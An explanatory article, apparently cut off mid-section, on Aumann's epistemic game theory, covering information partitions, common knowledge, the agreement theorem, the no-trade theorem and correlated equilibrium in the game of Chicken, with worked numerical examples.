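# Aumann's Bayesian rationality, common knowledge of rationality, and models of agents that relax them

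## Knowledge, common knowledge and rational choice in a game: the basic model

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends on what everyone chooses, as in an auction or when two drivers meet at a crossing. One branch, epistemic game theory, took shape in the 1980s and studies how people's choices depend on what they know and believe about one another. Much of it goes back to Robert Aumann, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Aumann treated the players of a game as Bayesians, who attach probabilities to everything they are unsure of, revise those probabilities when they learn something, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. He asked what follows if everyone knows that all the players are rational in this sense, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists call this condition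 common knowledge of rationality.

Aumann's model assumes too much to describe people accurately, and later researchers have relaxed almost every part of it. Some study players who are nearly sure of each other's rationality, who make mistakes, or who stop searching once they find a good enough option. These versions are easiest to understand as departures from Aumann's model, which one small example can illustrate.

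### A game and its equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that expresses how much the player likes the outcome. Suppose that Ann and Bob want to meet, and each must choose either the park or the station without seeing the other's choice. Both prefer the park. The payoffs below, with Ann's first in each cell, come from a coordination game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015).

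| | Bob: park | Bob: station |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: park** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: station** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is an action that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other, given what the others do or what the player believes they will do. If Bob goes to the park, Ann's best response is the park, which gives her a payoff of 3 instead of 0. If she thinks he will go there with probability *q*, her expected payoff is 3*q* from the park and 1 − *q* from the station, so the park is a best response whenever *q* is at least one quarter.

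A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. In this game, it is an equilibrium for both players to go to the park, and also for both to go to the station. If players may randomise, there is another equilibrium, in which each goes to the park with probability one quarter, leaving the other indifferent between the two places. The station equilibrium is worse for both players than the park equilibrium, but neither can do better by switching alone.

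The definition does not explain why anyone should play an equilibrium. Ann and Bob each have a reason to go to the station only if they expect the other to be there. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, wrote that this will sound circular to many people, "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". He granted that Nash equilibrium makes sense if each player somehow knows what the others are doing, but he thought this was a lot to assume. He instead put the players' knowledge into the model and examined what their rationality implies.

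### States, partitions and probabilities

The model is built from states of the world. A state is a full description of everything the players may be uncertain about, including what each of them does and knows. Four states are enough for Ann and Bob. In three of them, Bob has told Ann that he will be at the park, and he keeps his word. His window overlooks the road she would take to get there, but he is not always looking out of it.

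| State | What has happened | Ann goes to | Bob goes to | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann sets off for the park and Bob sees her; she does not notice him | park | park | 0.3 |
| 2 | Ann sets off for the park and Bob does not see her | park | park | 0.3 |
| 3 | Ann absent-mindedly heads for the station; Bob does not see her | station | park | 0.1 |
| 4 | Ann and Bob have agreed, face to face, on the station | station | station | 0.3 |

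A player's information partition divides the states into cells, and the player cannot tell apart states in the same cell. Ann cannot tell whether Bob saw her, so she cannot tell state 1 from state 2, and her partition is {1, 2}, {3}, {4}. When Bob has seen nobody, he cannot tell whether Ann took the road to the park while he was looking elsewhere or went to the station, so his partition is {1}, {2, 3}, {4}.

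The last column of the table gives the prior, the probabilities that a player holds before taking account of any private information. A player who learns which cell contains the true state rules out all states outside it, then divides the prior of each remaining state by the cell's total to get the posterior. If the true state is 2, Bob knows only that it is in {2, 3}, which has a total prior of 0.4, so he gives state 2 a probability of 0.3/0.4, or three quarters, and state 3 one quarter. Ann knows that the state is in {1, 2}, so she gives states 1 and 2 one half each and rules out state 3. They disagree about state 3 although they share a prior, because they have different information. The assumption that players share a prior is called the common prior assumption, and economists use it constantly, though some of them dispute it.

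It tends to bother people that each state already specifies what Ann and Bob do, which seems to leave them no choice. Aumann replied that the states express the view of an outside observer, who does not know what the players will want to do. The players need that view too. In state 1, Bob knows that he saw Ann, but he must still consider state 2 because Ann considers it possible and he has to think about what she thinks.

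The other worry is that working out what Ann knows about Bob's knowledge requires assuming that she knows his partition, and more generally that everyone knows everyone's. Aumann considered this assumption a tautology. If Ann were unsure whether Bob could tell state 2 from state 3, the description of state 2 would be incomplete, and state 2 would have to be split into several states. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, are less comfortable with the assumption. They accept it when the information comes from a physical process that everybody understands, as when two oil firms each take one soil sample from a tract and published experiments tell both how to interpret it. When people just arrive with their opinions, theorists can still construct a suitable set of states, but the construction does not supply a prior. Dekel and Gul therefore doubt that a common prior makes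 sense in such cases. Their objection does not invalidate the definitions below, but it limits the situations they describe well.

### Reading knowledge off the partitions

An event is a set of states. Let *E* be the event that Ann goes to the park, which is {1, 2}. A player knows an event in a given state if the event contains every state in the player's cell there. So Ann knows *E* in states 1 and 2, as she should, since it concerns her own action. Bob knows *E* only in state 1. He doesn't know it in state 2 because his cell there is {2, 3}, and Ann goes to the station in state 3.

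"Bob knows *E*" is therefore true only in state 1, so it is itself the event {1}, and the same rule determines whether Ann knows it. In state 1 she does not, because her cell is {1, 2} and Bob does not know *E* in state 2. She does not know it in any other state either. In state 1, however, Bob knows that Ann knows where she is going.

In this sense of knowledge, players can know only what is true, and they always know whether they know something. Knowing an event is also stricter than assigning it probability 1. A player may assign probability 1 to an event and still not know it, because the player cannot exclude a state with prior probability zero in which the event fails.

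### Common knowledge, defined twice

In state 1 both players know *E*, so *E* is mutual knowledge there, but common knowledge requires more. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class has heard that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else has. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, knows that they know that, and so on.

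Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) defined common knowledge between two people by such a chain, in which both know the event, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If *K*(*E*) is the set of states in which everyone knows *E*, then *E* is common knowledge at a state when that state belongs to *K*(*E*), *K*(*K*(*E*)), and every later set in the series. For Ann's trip to the park, *K*(*E*) is {1}. Ann can never tell that the state is 1, so *K*(*K*(*E*)) is empty and *E* is not common knowledge at any state.

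Common knowledge can be checked without going through the infinite chain link by link. An event is public if everyone knows it whenever it occurs. An event *F* is common knowledge at a state exactly when some public event *G* contains that state and lies wholly inside *F*. If there is such a *G*, everyone knows *G* at that state, and so everyone knows *F*. Since the states in which everyone knows *G* are exactly the states in *G*, everyone also knows that everyone knows *F*, and the same step gives every further link. Conversely, if every link of the chain holds for *F*, then everyone knows each link and hence knows all of them together, so the states where *F* is common knowledge themselves form a public event inside *F*.

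Now let *F* be the event that Bob goes to the park, {1, 2, 3}. It is public, since Ann's cells {1, 2} and {3} lie inside it, and so do Bob's cells {1} and {2, 3}. The chain gives the same result, because *K*(*F*) and every later set are also {1, 2, 3}. The two definitions agree for *E* as well. A public event that contains state 1 must contain state 2, because Ann cannot separate them, and must then contain state 3, because Bob cannot separate 2 from 3. The smallest public event containing state 1 is therefore {1, 2, 3}, which does not fit inside {1, 2}. *E* is not common knowledge in state 1 because, although both players have ruled out state 3, Ann cannot rule out that Bob considers it possible.

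The smallest public events always form a partition, here {1, 2, 3} and {4}. This partition is called the meet, or finest common coarsening, of the players' partitions. Rasmusen (2009), in *Notes on Common Knowledge*, applies the test to an example with seven states. Alpha has the cells {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6, 7}, and Beta has {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5, 6, 7}. In state 1 both players know the event {1, 2, 3, 7}, but it is not common knowledge, because the smallest public event there is {1, 2, 3, 4} and state 4 is not in {1, 2, 3, 7}. Rasmusen then pairs Alpha with Gamma, who can tell states 1 to 4 apart. The smallest public event in state 1 is now {1, 2}, so {1, 2, 3, 7} is common knowledge between Alpha and Gamma, even though Alpha's information is unchanged.

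### Rationality as an event

Aumann called a player Bayes rational at a state if the action the player takes there has at least as high an expected payoff, given the player's information, as any other action would have had. Let *P*ᵢ(ω) be the cell of player *i* that contains the state ω, let *s*ᵢ be the action of player *i* and *s*₋ᵢ the actions of everyone else, and let *u*ᵢ be the payoff. Player *i* is Bayes rational at ω if, for every alternative action *a*,

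Σ *p*(ω′ | *P*ᵢ(ω)) · *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ(ω), *s*₋ᵢ(ω′)) ≥ Σ *p*(ω′ | *P*ᵢ(ω)) · *u*ᵢ(*a*, *s*₋ᵢ(ω′)),

where both sums run over the states ω′ in the cell and *p*(ω′ | *P*ᵢ(ω)) is the posterior. The left side is what player *i* expects from the action actually taken, and the right side is what *a* would bring if everybody else carried on as before.

In state 2, Bob believes with probability ¾ that Ann is on her way to the park, so his expected payoff is ¾ × 3 = 2.25 from the park and ¼ × 1 = 0.25 from the station. He goes to the park and is therefore Bayes rational. The same calculation makes him Bayes rational in state 3, where he ends up waiting alone with a payoff of 0, because Bayes rationality depends on the player's information, not on the outcome. Ann is not Bayes rational in state 3, because she knows that Bob will be at the park but goes to the station, where she gets 0 instead of 3. She is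 Bayes rational in every other state.

So both players are rational in states 1, 2 and 4, and "both are rational" is the event {1, 2, 4}, which Ann and Bob may or may not know. In state 2, Bob does not know it, because he thinks Ann may have gone to the station. In state 1, both know it, but it is not common knowledge, because Ann thinks the state may be 2, where Bob does not know that she is rational. Their rationality is common knowledge only in state 4, after the open agreement.

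Rationality and knowledge of others' rationality are separate assumptions. Ann's rationality means only that she responds well to her beliefs, however odd they are. If she also knows that Bob is rational, she cannot expect him to take an action that would be a mistake whatever he believed. Each further level of knowledge about rationality restricts her beliefs about his beliefs in the same way.

Players can end up in a Nash equilibrium without common knowledge of rationality. In states 1 and 2, Ann and Bob both go to the park, which is an equilibrium, but their rationality is not common knowledge. Halpern and Moses (2018) note the general point in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* and credit it to a 1995 paper by Aumann and Adam Brandenburger.

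Aumann's 1987 theorem assumes that every player is rational at every state, which amounts to common knowledge of rationality. The set of all states is a public event, since everyone always knows that one of the states is the true one, so whatever holds at all of them is common knowledge. Conversely, suppose that rationality is common knowledge at the true state. Then it holds throughout the smallest public event around that state, and we can delete every state outside that event. No posterior changes, because no player at any remaining state considered the deleted states possible. If the true state is 4, for instance, we can delete states 1 to 3, and Ann's blunder with them, which leaves a one-state model in which everyone is rational. Without the deletion, the two conditions are not equivalent, as Halpern and Moses point out. In the full example, rationality is common knowledge at state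 4 but fails at state 3.

### Where the parts came from

Aumann built the model from ideas that others had developed for other purposes. The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived a person's probabilities and utilities together from that person's preferences, but as far as Aumann knew, he never dealt formally with more than one decision-maker at a time. John Harsanyi, in a series of papers that began in 1967, studied players who lack information about each other's payoffs and so face an apparently endless regress of expectations about expectations. He avoided the regress by giving each player a "type" that summarizes the player's private information and beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis used common knowledge to explain social conventions, including language. His book *Convention* (1969) contains the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge,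 though the sociologist Morris Friedell had treated the idea mathematically in a report two years earlier. In 1974 Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium, the solution that his 1987 theorem would derive from common knowledge of rationality and a common prior. In 1976 he formulated common knowledge in terms of partitions and proved a theorem that does not concern games: if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal.

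## Two forecasters with the same prior: why they cannot agree to disagree

In state 2 of the meeting example, Ann rules out state 3, in which she heads for the station by mistake, while Bob gives it a probability of one quarter. If Ann phoned Bob and told him her probability, he could rule out state 3 too, and his probability would also fall to zero. Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976 shows more generally that people with the same prior "cannot agree to disagree" about an event once their posteriors for it are common knowledge.

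The theorem is only about beliefs, so the two people could be forecasters who have no payoffs and choose no actions. They must share a prior and update it by Bayes' rule, but they need not maximise anything, so they need not be Bayes rational in the sense defined for games.

Aumann published the result with some diffidence, because the proof is trivial once the framework is in place. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that when they came across the paper as students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe the result.

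### The proof

Suppose it is common knowledge at the true state that forecaster 1 gives the event *A* probability *q*₁ and forecaster 2 gives it probability *q*₂. Let *P* be the smallest public event that contains the true state.

"Forecaster 1's posterior is *q*₁" is itself an event, and since it is common knowledge, it holds at every state in *P*. Because *P* is public, it consists of whole cells of forecaster 1's partition, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. Forecaster 1 would therefore announce *q*₁ in each of these cells, not only in the one that contains the true state. By the definition of a posterior,

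*p*(*A* ∩ *C*ⱼ) = *q*₁ · *p*(*C*ⱼ) for every cell *C*ⱼ in *P*.

Adding these equations over all the cells gives *p*(*A* ∩ *P*) = *q*₁ · *p*(*P*), so *q*₁ is the probability of *A* given *P*. For example, if the forecast is 30 per cent in every cell, it is also 30 per cent for the cells taken together. Forecaster 2 divides *P* into different cells, but the same addition shows that *q*₂ is also the probability of *A* given *P*, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

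The common prior matters only at the last step. If the forecasters had different priors, each posterior would still equal that forecaster's own probability of *A* given *P*. Any disagreement that was common knowledge would then be the same one they would have if they knew only the public information.

Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, prove a version of the theorem that needs no common prior over all the states. The two people need only hold the same probabilities when they have the same information, provided that each reasons consistently, is certain of their own beliefs, and treats whatever they are certain of as part of their information. Yang and Brandenburger also show why Aumann had to assume that every cell has a positive prior probability. In their example there are four states, *a* to *d*, and Alice and Bob both start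 certain of *d*. The true state is *b*. Alice learns that it is *b* or *c*, and Bob that it is *a*, *b* or *c*. Both had given probability zero to what they learned, so their prior does not determine what they should now believe. Alice may become certain of *b* and Bob of *c*, with each certain of the other's view, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on.

### Knowing each other's numbers is not enough

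The theorem's conclusion can fail if the forecasters only know each other's posteriors. Aumann's example has four equally likely states. Forecaster 1 has the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4}, forecaster 2 has {1, 2, 3} and {4}, and the event is {1, 4}. In state 1, forecaster 1 assigns the event probability 1/2 and forecaster 2 assigns it 1/3. Each can work out the other's posterior. But forecaster 2 considers state 3 possible, and in state 3 forecaster 1 would not know whether forecaster 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1. Forecaster 2 therefore does not know that forecaster 1 knows forecaster 2's posterior, so they can still disagree.

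In 1982 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that if two people with a common prior and finitely many states keep announcing their posteriors in turn, they eventually agree. Suppose there are nine equally likely states, the true state is 1, and the event is {3, 4}. Ann's cells are now {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}.

| Announcement | States it rules out publicly | Reason | States left |
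|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | There she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5, 6 | There he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 4 | There she would now have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | none | He would say this in all three states | 1 to 3 |

Ann's second announcement lets Bob rule out state 4. In that state, she would have started with the cell {4, 5, 6}. She would have used Bob's answer of 1/2 to rule out 5 and 6, and become certain of the event. Since she repeats 1/3 instead, Bob rules out state 4, and his probability drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

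As in Aumann's example, Ann and Bob could each work out the other's number before either spoke, so Bob learns nothing new about the state from Ann's first announcement, and she learns nothing new from his reply. The two announcements only make public what each had already worked out privately, but without them Bob would learn nothing when Ann repeated her number. If he took the repetition for stubbornness and ignored it, he would stay at 1/2.

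The exchange must end in agreement. Each announcement either removes states from the public list or leaves it unchanged, and a finite list can shrink only a finite number of times. Once neither forecaster's announcement would remove a state, each forecaster's announcement would be the same at every remaining state. Both posteriors are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

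### Agreement without pooled information

Each forecaster asks what the other must have seen to hold their opinion. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a post on the forum LessWrong reviewing the 1982 paper, contrasts this process with haggling in a market, where one side bids 10 per cent, the other bids 90 and they settle somewhere between. Sometimes the result still looks like a compromise. In an example of Aumann's, two people know nothing about a coin's bias and each privately watches one toss. One sees heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 probability of landing heads, while the other sees tails and gives it 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each infers the other's toss, and both move to 1/2.

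In a different example from the review, sharing estimates makes both people more confident. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side nine times in ten. Someone tosses it twice, and two people each see one toss, chosen separately at random, so they may have seen the same one. Both see heads, and both are 90 per cent sure that the coin favours heads. After one of them announces this, the other becomes about 94 per cent sure, because the announcement reveals a second sighting of heads that may come from a different toss. The first person then moves to the same estimate, which is higher than any compromise between their original estimates.

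They would have done better to compare tosses. If they had seen different tosses, they would have been nearly 99 per cent sure, and if they had seen the same toss, they would have stayed at 90. Two people can agree on a probability without having pooled their information, and the information they miss can matter much more than it does here. Suppose two people each roll a fair die in private and both get a six. Each gives probability 1/6 to the event that the rolls match, and since they would do so whatever they had rolled, their probabilities are common knowledge. They agree from the start, and they learn nothing by announcing their probabilities. If they told each other their rolls, they would know that the rolls match.

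Lehrer and Samet, in *Agreeing to agree*, describe when agreement of this kind is possible. There must be a finite set of states at which it is common knowledge that neither person can tell whether the event occurred, and this must remain true if the set itself becomes common knowledge. The dice example meets this condition, but it also depends on the coincidence that every roll leads to exactly the same posterior. If the six faces have slightly different probabilities, say between 16.4 and 17 per cent, the announced probability reveals the roll. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such coincidences are rare in a precise sense. Ann and Bob lose nothing in the nine-state exchange, because comparing their cells would also have left them with states 1, 2 and 3.

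### From beliefs to trade

Two people who disagree about a probability can bet on it, so the theorem ought to have consequences for markets. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) consider people who trade until no further exchange could help one of them without harming another. Each then receives private information, such as a report on the grain harvest, and the market reopens. The traders do not enjoy risk for its own sake, and they agree on how likely each report would be if the harvest were good and how likely if it were poor. This assumption is weaker than a common prior, because they may still disagree about the chance of a good harvest.

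Milgrom and Stokey proved that these traders have no reason to trade again. If it is common knowledge that a trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, everyone is indifferent between making it and not. If they all strictly dislike risk, they do not trade at all.

The proof averages over cells, as Aumann's does. Suppose everyone's willingness to trade is common knowledge and one trader expects a real gain. In every cell inside the smallest public event, each trader expects to do at least as well with the trade as without it. Before the reports arrived, the traders could therefore have signed a contract to make this trade if that public event occurred. On average over the cells, the contract would have helped one of them and harmed nobody. Since they interpret the reports the same way and do not enjoy risk, a contract that depended only on the harvest would have served them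 just as well. But they had already made every mutually beneficial contract of that kind, so the supposition is false.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a bet. There are five possible signals and two outcomes, here a good harvest and a poor one, with these joint probabilities:

| Signal | Good harvest | Poor harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
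| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Trader 1 has the cells {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, and trader 2 has {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. They consider a bet in which trader 1 wins a dollar from trader 2 if the harvest is good and loses a dollar if it is poor. The signal is 3. Trader 1 knows that it is 3 or 4 and assigns probability 2/3 to a good harvest. Trader 2 knows that it is 2 or 3 and assigns probability 2/3 to a poor harvest. If they act on these probabilities, both accept the bet.

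The traders also accept the bet if each asks whether the other would want it but reasons no further. Trader 1 can see that trader 2's own information would favour the bet at signal 3 and at signal 4, where trader 2 would put the probability of a poor harvest at 5/9. Trader 1 therefore seems to learn nothing from trader 2's willingness to bet.

A trader who reasons fully starts from the extreme signals. At signal 1, trader 2 knows that a good harvest is likely and refuses. So if trader 1 has the cell {1, 2} and trader 2 accepts, the signal must be 2, where trader 1 has only a one in four chance of winning and should refuse. In the same way, trader 1 refuses at signal 5, so trader 2 should refuse with the cell {4, 5}. Both could accept only at signal 3, where the bet is even, and a trader who dislikes risk even slightly will turn it down. The economist Milton Harris called the result the Groucho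 Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

Unlike the forecasters, the traders have to care about payoffs and rely on one another to choose well. The theorem rules out only trade motivated solely by private information. People who have not yet insured themselves, or who need cash, still have reasons to buy and sell.

### What lasting disagreement shows

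Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, observe that people continue to disagree even when their disagreement is common knowledge. If so, at least one of the theorem's other assumptions must fail, but the theorem does not identify which.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reply that such disagreements are never quite common knowledge seems rather ad hoc in some cases and is doubtful as a general explanation of differences of opinion. Pacuit and Yang (2025), reviewing earlier results in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, also note that a slight shortfall from common knowledge does not allow a large disagreement.

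Imperfect updating is a more promising explanation. Aumann suggested that people who respect each other's judgement may still suspect each other of systematic bias, and reported the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people disregard unpleasant information. Geanakoplos lists other failings, such as taking a signal at face value and missing what else it implies, or not noticing when nothing happens. Bob would make the second mistake if he ignored Ann's repeated 1/3.

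The remaining explanation is that people have different priors. Aumann acknowledged that strong disagreement between people who respect each other might count as evidence against a common prior, though he did not find it conclusive. People with different priors can still eventually agree. *Change My View?* (2026) cites a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which says that two Bayesians with non-dogmatic priors who observe the same endless stream of evidence come to agree about the future.

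In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue that the theorem holds even if almost every assumption except the common prior is weakened, so different priors must explain most disagreement. People could not genetically inherit a separate opinion on every topic they argue about, but they could inherit a tendency to trust their own reasoning over other people's. Together with chance influences such as mood, this tendency would produce disagreements on any subject. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Yet people object when others favour themselves without evidence. Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people break the standards of rationality to which they hold others, and they tentatively conclude that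 most disagreements are dishonest.

"Dishonest" is a strong word for this, since it covers people who sincerely believe what they say and have deceived only themselves. The survey shows that people overrate themselves, but it does not show that this causes most of their disagreements. Cowen and Hanson concede that their charge does not apply to anyone who considers self-favouring priors rational and stops criticising them in others.

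Some disagreements may also arise because the inference is hard. The LessWrong review points out that someone who hears the other side's new probability may have no idea what evidence it implies, and recommends sharing observations and analysis instead. Cowen and Hanson partly answer this with Hanson's earlier result that even people with limited ability to calculate cannot agree to disagree about facts if they want to come close to Bayesian estimates, make a few simple calculations, and would not agree to disagree about matters where private information is irrelevant. Cowen and Hanson add that academics who know the theory still disagree, even with one another.

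*Rational Dialogues* contains a more general reply. Its theorem implies that no finite record of two people's opinions, however odd, can prove them irrational unless one of them claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. Two Bayesians with a common prior could both say 1/4 twice and then jump together to 3/4. They could also repeat two different numbers to each other for any finite number of rounds before agreeing. The proof constructs a model that produces the conversation, working backwards from the end. To put a new remark at the front, it adds extra states, weighted so that the first speaker would make the remark whatever they had observed, which means the remark reveals nothing. In the extra states the second speaker would be certain of the answer, so any less certain reply rules those states out, and the conversation continues as before.

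A pattern across many conversations is harder to explain away than a single conversation. Among Bayesians with a common prior, someone who has heard only the announcements should expect the next opinion to equal the last one on average. After Ann first says 1/3, for example, a listener knows that the state is between 1 and 6. Bob will say 1/2 in four of these states and 0 in the other two, which averages 1/3. Cowen and Hanson argue that real people fail this test, citing everyday experience and a laboratory experiment by Hanson and William Nelson. If one person says that a car is six years old and the other says three, the first person's next estimate will usually be above three. That is good evidence against Bayesian updating from a common prior, but honest people who give too little weight to what others tell them would produce the same pattern.

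## The game of Chicken: how rationality and a common prior give correlated equilibrium

Players in a game, unlike people exchanging forecasts, must act on their beliefs, and each player's best action depends on what the others do. Aumann's 1987 theorem shows that if the players share a prior and each is Bayes rational at every state, the patterns of play that can arise are the correlated equilibria. These include every Nash equilibrium, but in some games, such as Chicken, they also include patterns that are better for everyone.

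In Chicken, Ann and Bob drive towards each other, and each must either swerve or drive on. The payoffs below, with Ann's first in each cell, come from Aumann.

| | Bob: swerve | Bob: drive on |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ann: drive on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If Bob drives on, Ann should swerve, because she gets 2 instead of 0. If he swerves, she should drive on, because she gets 7 instead of 6. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria without randomising, and in each, one driver swerves and the other drives on.

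In the third equilibrium both drivers randomise. If Bob swerves with probability *q*, Ann expects 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from swerving and 7*q* from driving on. She is indifferent when *q* is two thirds, and since the game is symmetric, she must also swerve with probability two thirds to keep Bob indifferent. Each then expects a payoff of 4⅔, and they crash one time in nine. They could avoid crashes by tossing a coin that both can see to decide who swerves. But then they would never both swerve, and each would average only 4½.

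### Private instructions

Suppose instead that a friend draws one of three cards, each with probability one third. On one card both drivers swerve, on another only Ann does, and on the last only Bob does. The friend tells each driver what to do but not what the other was told.

If Ann hears "drive on", she knows that Bob has heard "swerve", so she gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by swerving. If she hears "swerve", Bob is equally likely to have heard either instruction. Swerving then gives her (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and driving on would give her (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Ann does best to obey in both cases, and so does Bob. Each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average.

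The drivers' payoffs add up to 10 with the cards, compared with 9 in the two Nash equilibria without randomising and 9⅓ in the third, so no lottery among the Nash equilibria does as well. Each driver's instruction must stay secret from the other, because if Ann heard "swerve" and knew that Bob had heard it too, she would drive on.

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player gains by departing, once told their own part. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that Ann's part is *a* and Bob's is *b*, and let *u* be Ann's payoff. The condition for Ann is that, for every part *a* and every alternative *a*′,

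Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) · [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over Bob's actions *b*. Dividing by the total probability of *a* turns *p*(*a*, *b*) into Ann's posterior after she hears *a*, so the condition means that obeying is a best response. Bob must meet the same condition with his own payoffs.

A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two parts are statistically independent, so Ann learns nothing about Bob's part from hearing her own. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria because their conditions are linear in the probabilities. In Chicken, a driver who hears "swerve" has no incentive to drive on exactly when the card on which both swerve is at most twice as likely as the card on which only that driver does. The drivers' total payoff is highest when the card on which both swerve has probability one half and the other two have one quarter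 each, which gives each driver 5¼. If the card on which both swerve were any more likely, at least one driver who heard "swerve" would be confident enough of the other's swerving to drive on.

Correlation does not help in every game. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 6 and leaves the other with 0. If they tossed a coin to decide which of them should defect, they would average 3 each. But the player chosen to cooperate would get 1 by defecting and only 0 by cooperating, so that player would defect too.

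### The theorem and its converse

Aumann proved that if the players have a common prior and each is Bayes rational at every state, which amounts to common knowledge of rationality, then the distribution of their joint actions, computed from the prior, is a correlated equilibrium. Nobody has to choose the probabilities and hand out instructions, as the friend does in the card story.

To prove it, take any cell *C* of Ann's partition. Ann knows what she is doing, so she takes the same action *a* at every state in *C*. Let *b*(ω) be Bob's action at the state ω. Because Ann is Bayes rational, no alternative *a*′ would have brought her more on average in that cell:

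Σ *p*(ω) · [*u*(*a*, *b*(ω)) − *u*(*a*′, *b*(ω))] ≥ 0, where the sum runs over the states ω in *C*.

Ann may take action *a* in several cells, for a different reason in each. Adding the inequalities for these cells gives a sum over every state at which she takes *a*. Grouping those states by Bob's action turns this sum into the condition for a correlated equilibrium. The same steps work for Bob, which completes the proof.

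As in the agreement theorem, what holds in every cell also holds for their union. If swerving is best for Ann whichever of two things she learns, it is also best when she knows only that one of them is true. The common prior is necessary because Ann's inequalities use her prior and Bob's use his. If the priors differ, there may be no single distribution that satisfies both sets of inequalities.

Conversely, any correlated equilibrium can arise among Bayes rational players with a common prior. To construct the model, let each joint action that has positive probability be a state, use the probabilities as the prior, and let each player know only their own action. For the three cards, this gives three equally likely states:

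| State | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | swerves | swerves |
| 2 | swerves | drives on |
| 3 | drives on | swerves |

Ann's partition is {1, 2}, {3} and Bob's is {1, 3}, {2}. The same calculation that showed obeying the friend was best also shows that each player is Bayes rational at every state.

Together, the theorem and its converse show exactly which patterns of play are consistent with the assumptions. Chicken has infinitely many, including the one in which Ann always drives on and Bob always swerves, so the theorem does not predict what two particular drivers will do, but it does limit how likely a crash is. A driver is willing to drive on only if the other driver is at least twice as likely to swerve as to drive on. Each outcome in which only one of them swerves must therefore be at least twice as likely as a crash, so a crash has a prior probability of at most one fifth.

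### Why nobody needs to draw a card

On the traditional view, a player who uses a mixed strategy chooses an action by flipping a coin or spinning a wheel. Aumann found it hard to accept that serious people would make important decisions this way. A player in a mixed equilibrium also gains nothing by randomising, since the only purpose is to keep the others from changing their behaviour. John Harsanyi had offered another interpretation in 1973, in which each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways that only that player can see. Each player then has a definite best action, which looks random to the others because they cannot predict it.

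Aumann also dropped the variation in payoffs. In his model each player chooses a definite action, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about it, so the drivers don't need a coin or a friend with cards. Ann knows whether she will swerve, but Bob doesn't know her reasons, so he assigns a probability to her swerving.

On this interpretation, a mixed Nash equilibrium is a special case. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, Ann thinks Bob will swerve with probability two thirds whatever she is about to do, and Bob can work this out. In the three-state model, when she drives on she is certain that Bob will swerve, but when she swerves she gives this a probability of one half. If Bob swerves, he cannot tell which of these beliefs she holds. Aumann thought such uncertainty about other people's beliefs was often essential to real situations, and mixed strategies cannot represent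 it.

With three players, correlation can also describe what one player believes about the other two. Suppose two managers went to the same business school. A competitor who does not know what the school teaches may expect them to act alike, even though they do not collude, without being able to guess how they will act. Aumann gives a game in which this ignorance helps everyone. The first two players match their actions in one of two equally likely ways, and the third is sure that they will match but does not know which way. The third player's best action then gives each player a payoff of 2. If the third player knew which way the others would match, a different action would give the third player a payoff of 3 and the others 0. In the game's mixed Nash equilibria, where the players' actions are independent, nobody gets more than 1.

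### A player's own choice as evidence

Because each state specifies everyone's actions, Ann's belief about Bob depends on what she does. In the three-state model, when she drives on she is sure that he will swerve, but when she swerves she is not. If Ann took this to mean that driving on would make Bob swerve, she would always drive on and expect a payoff of 7.

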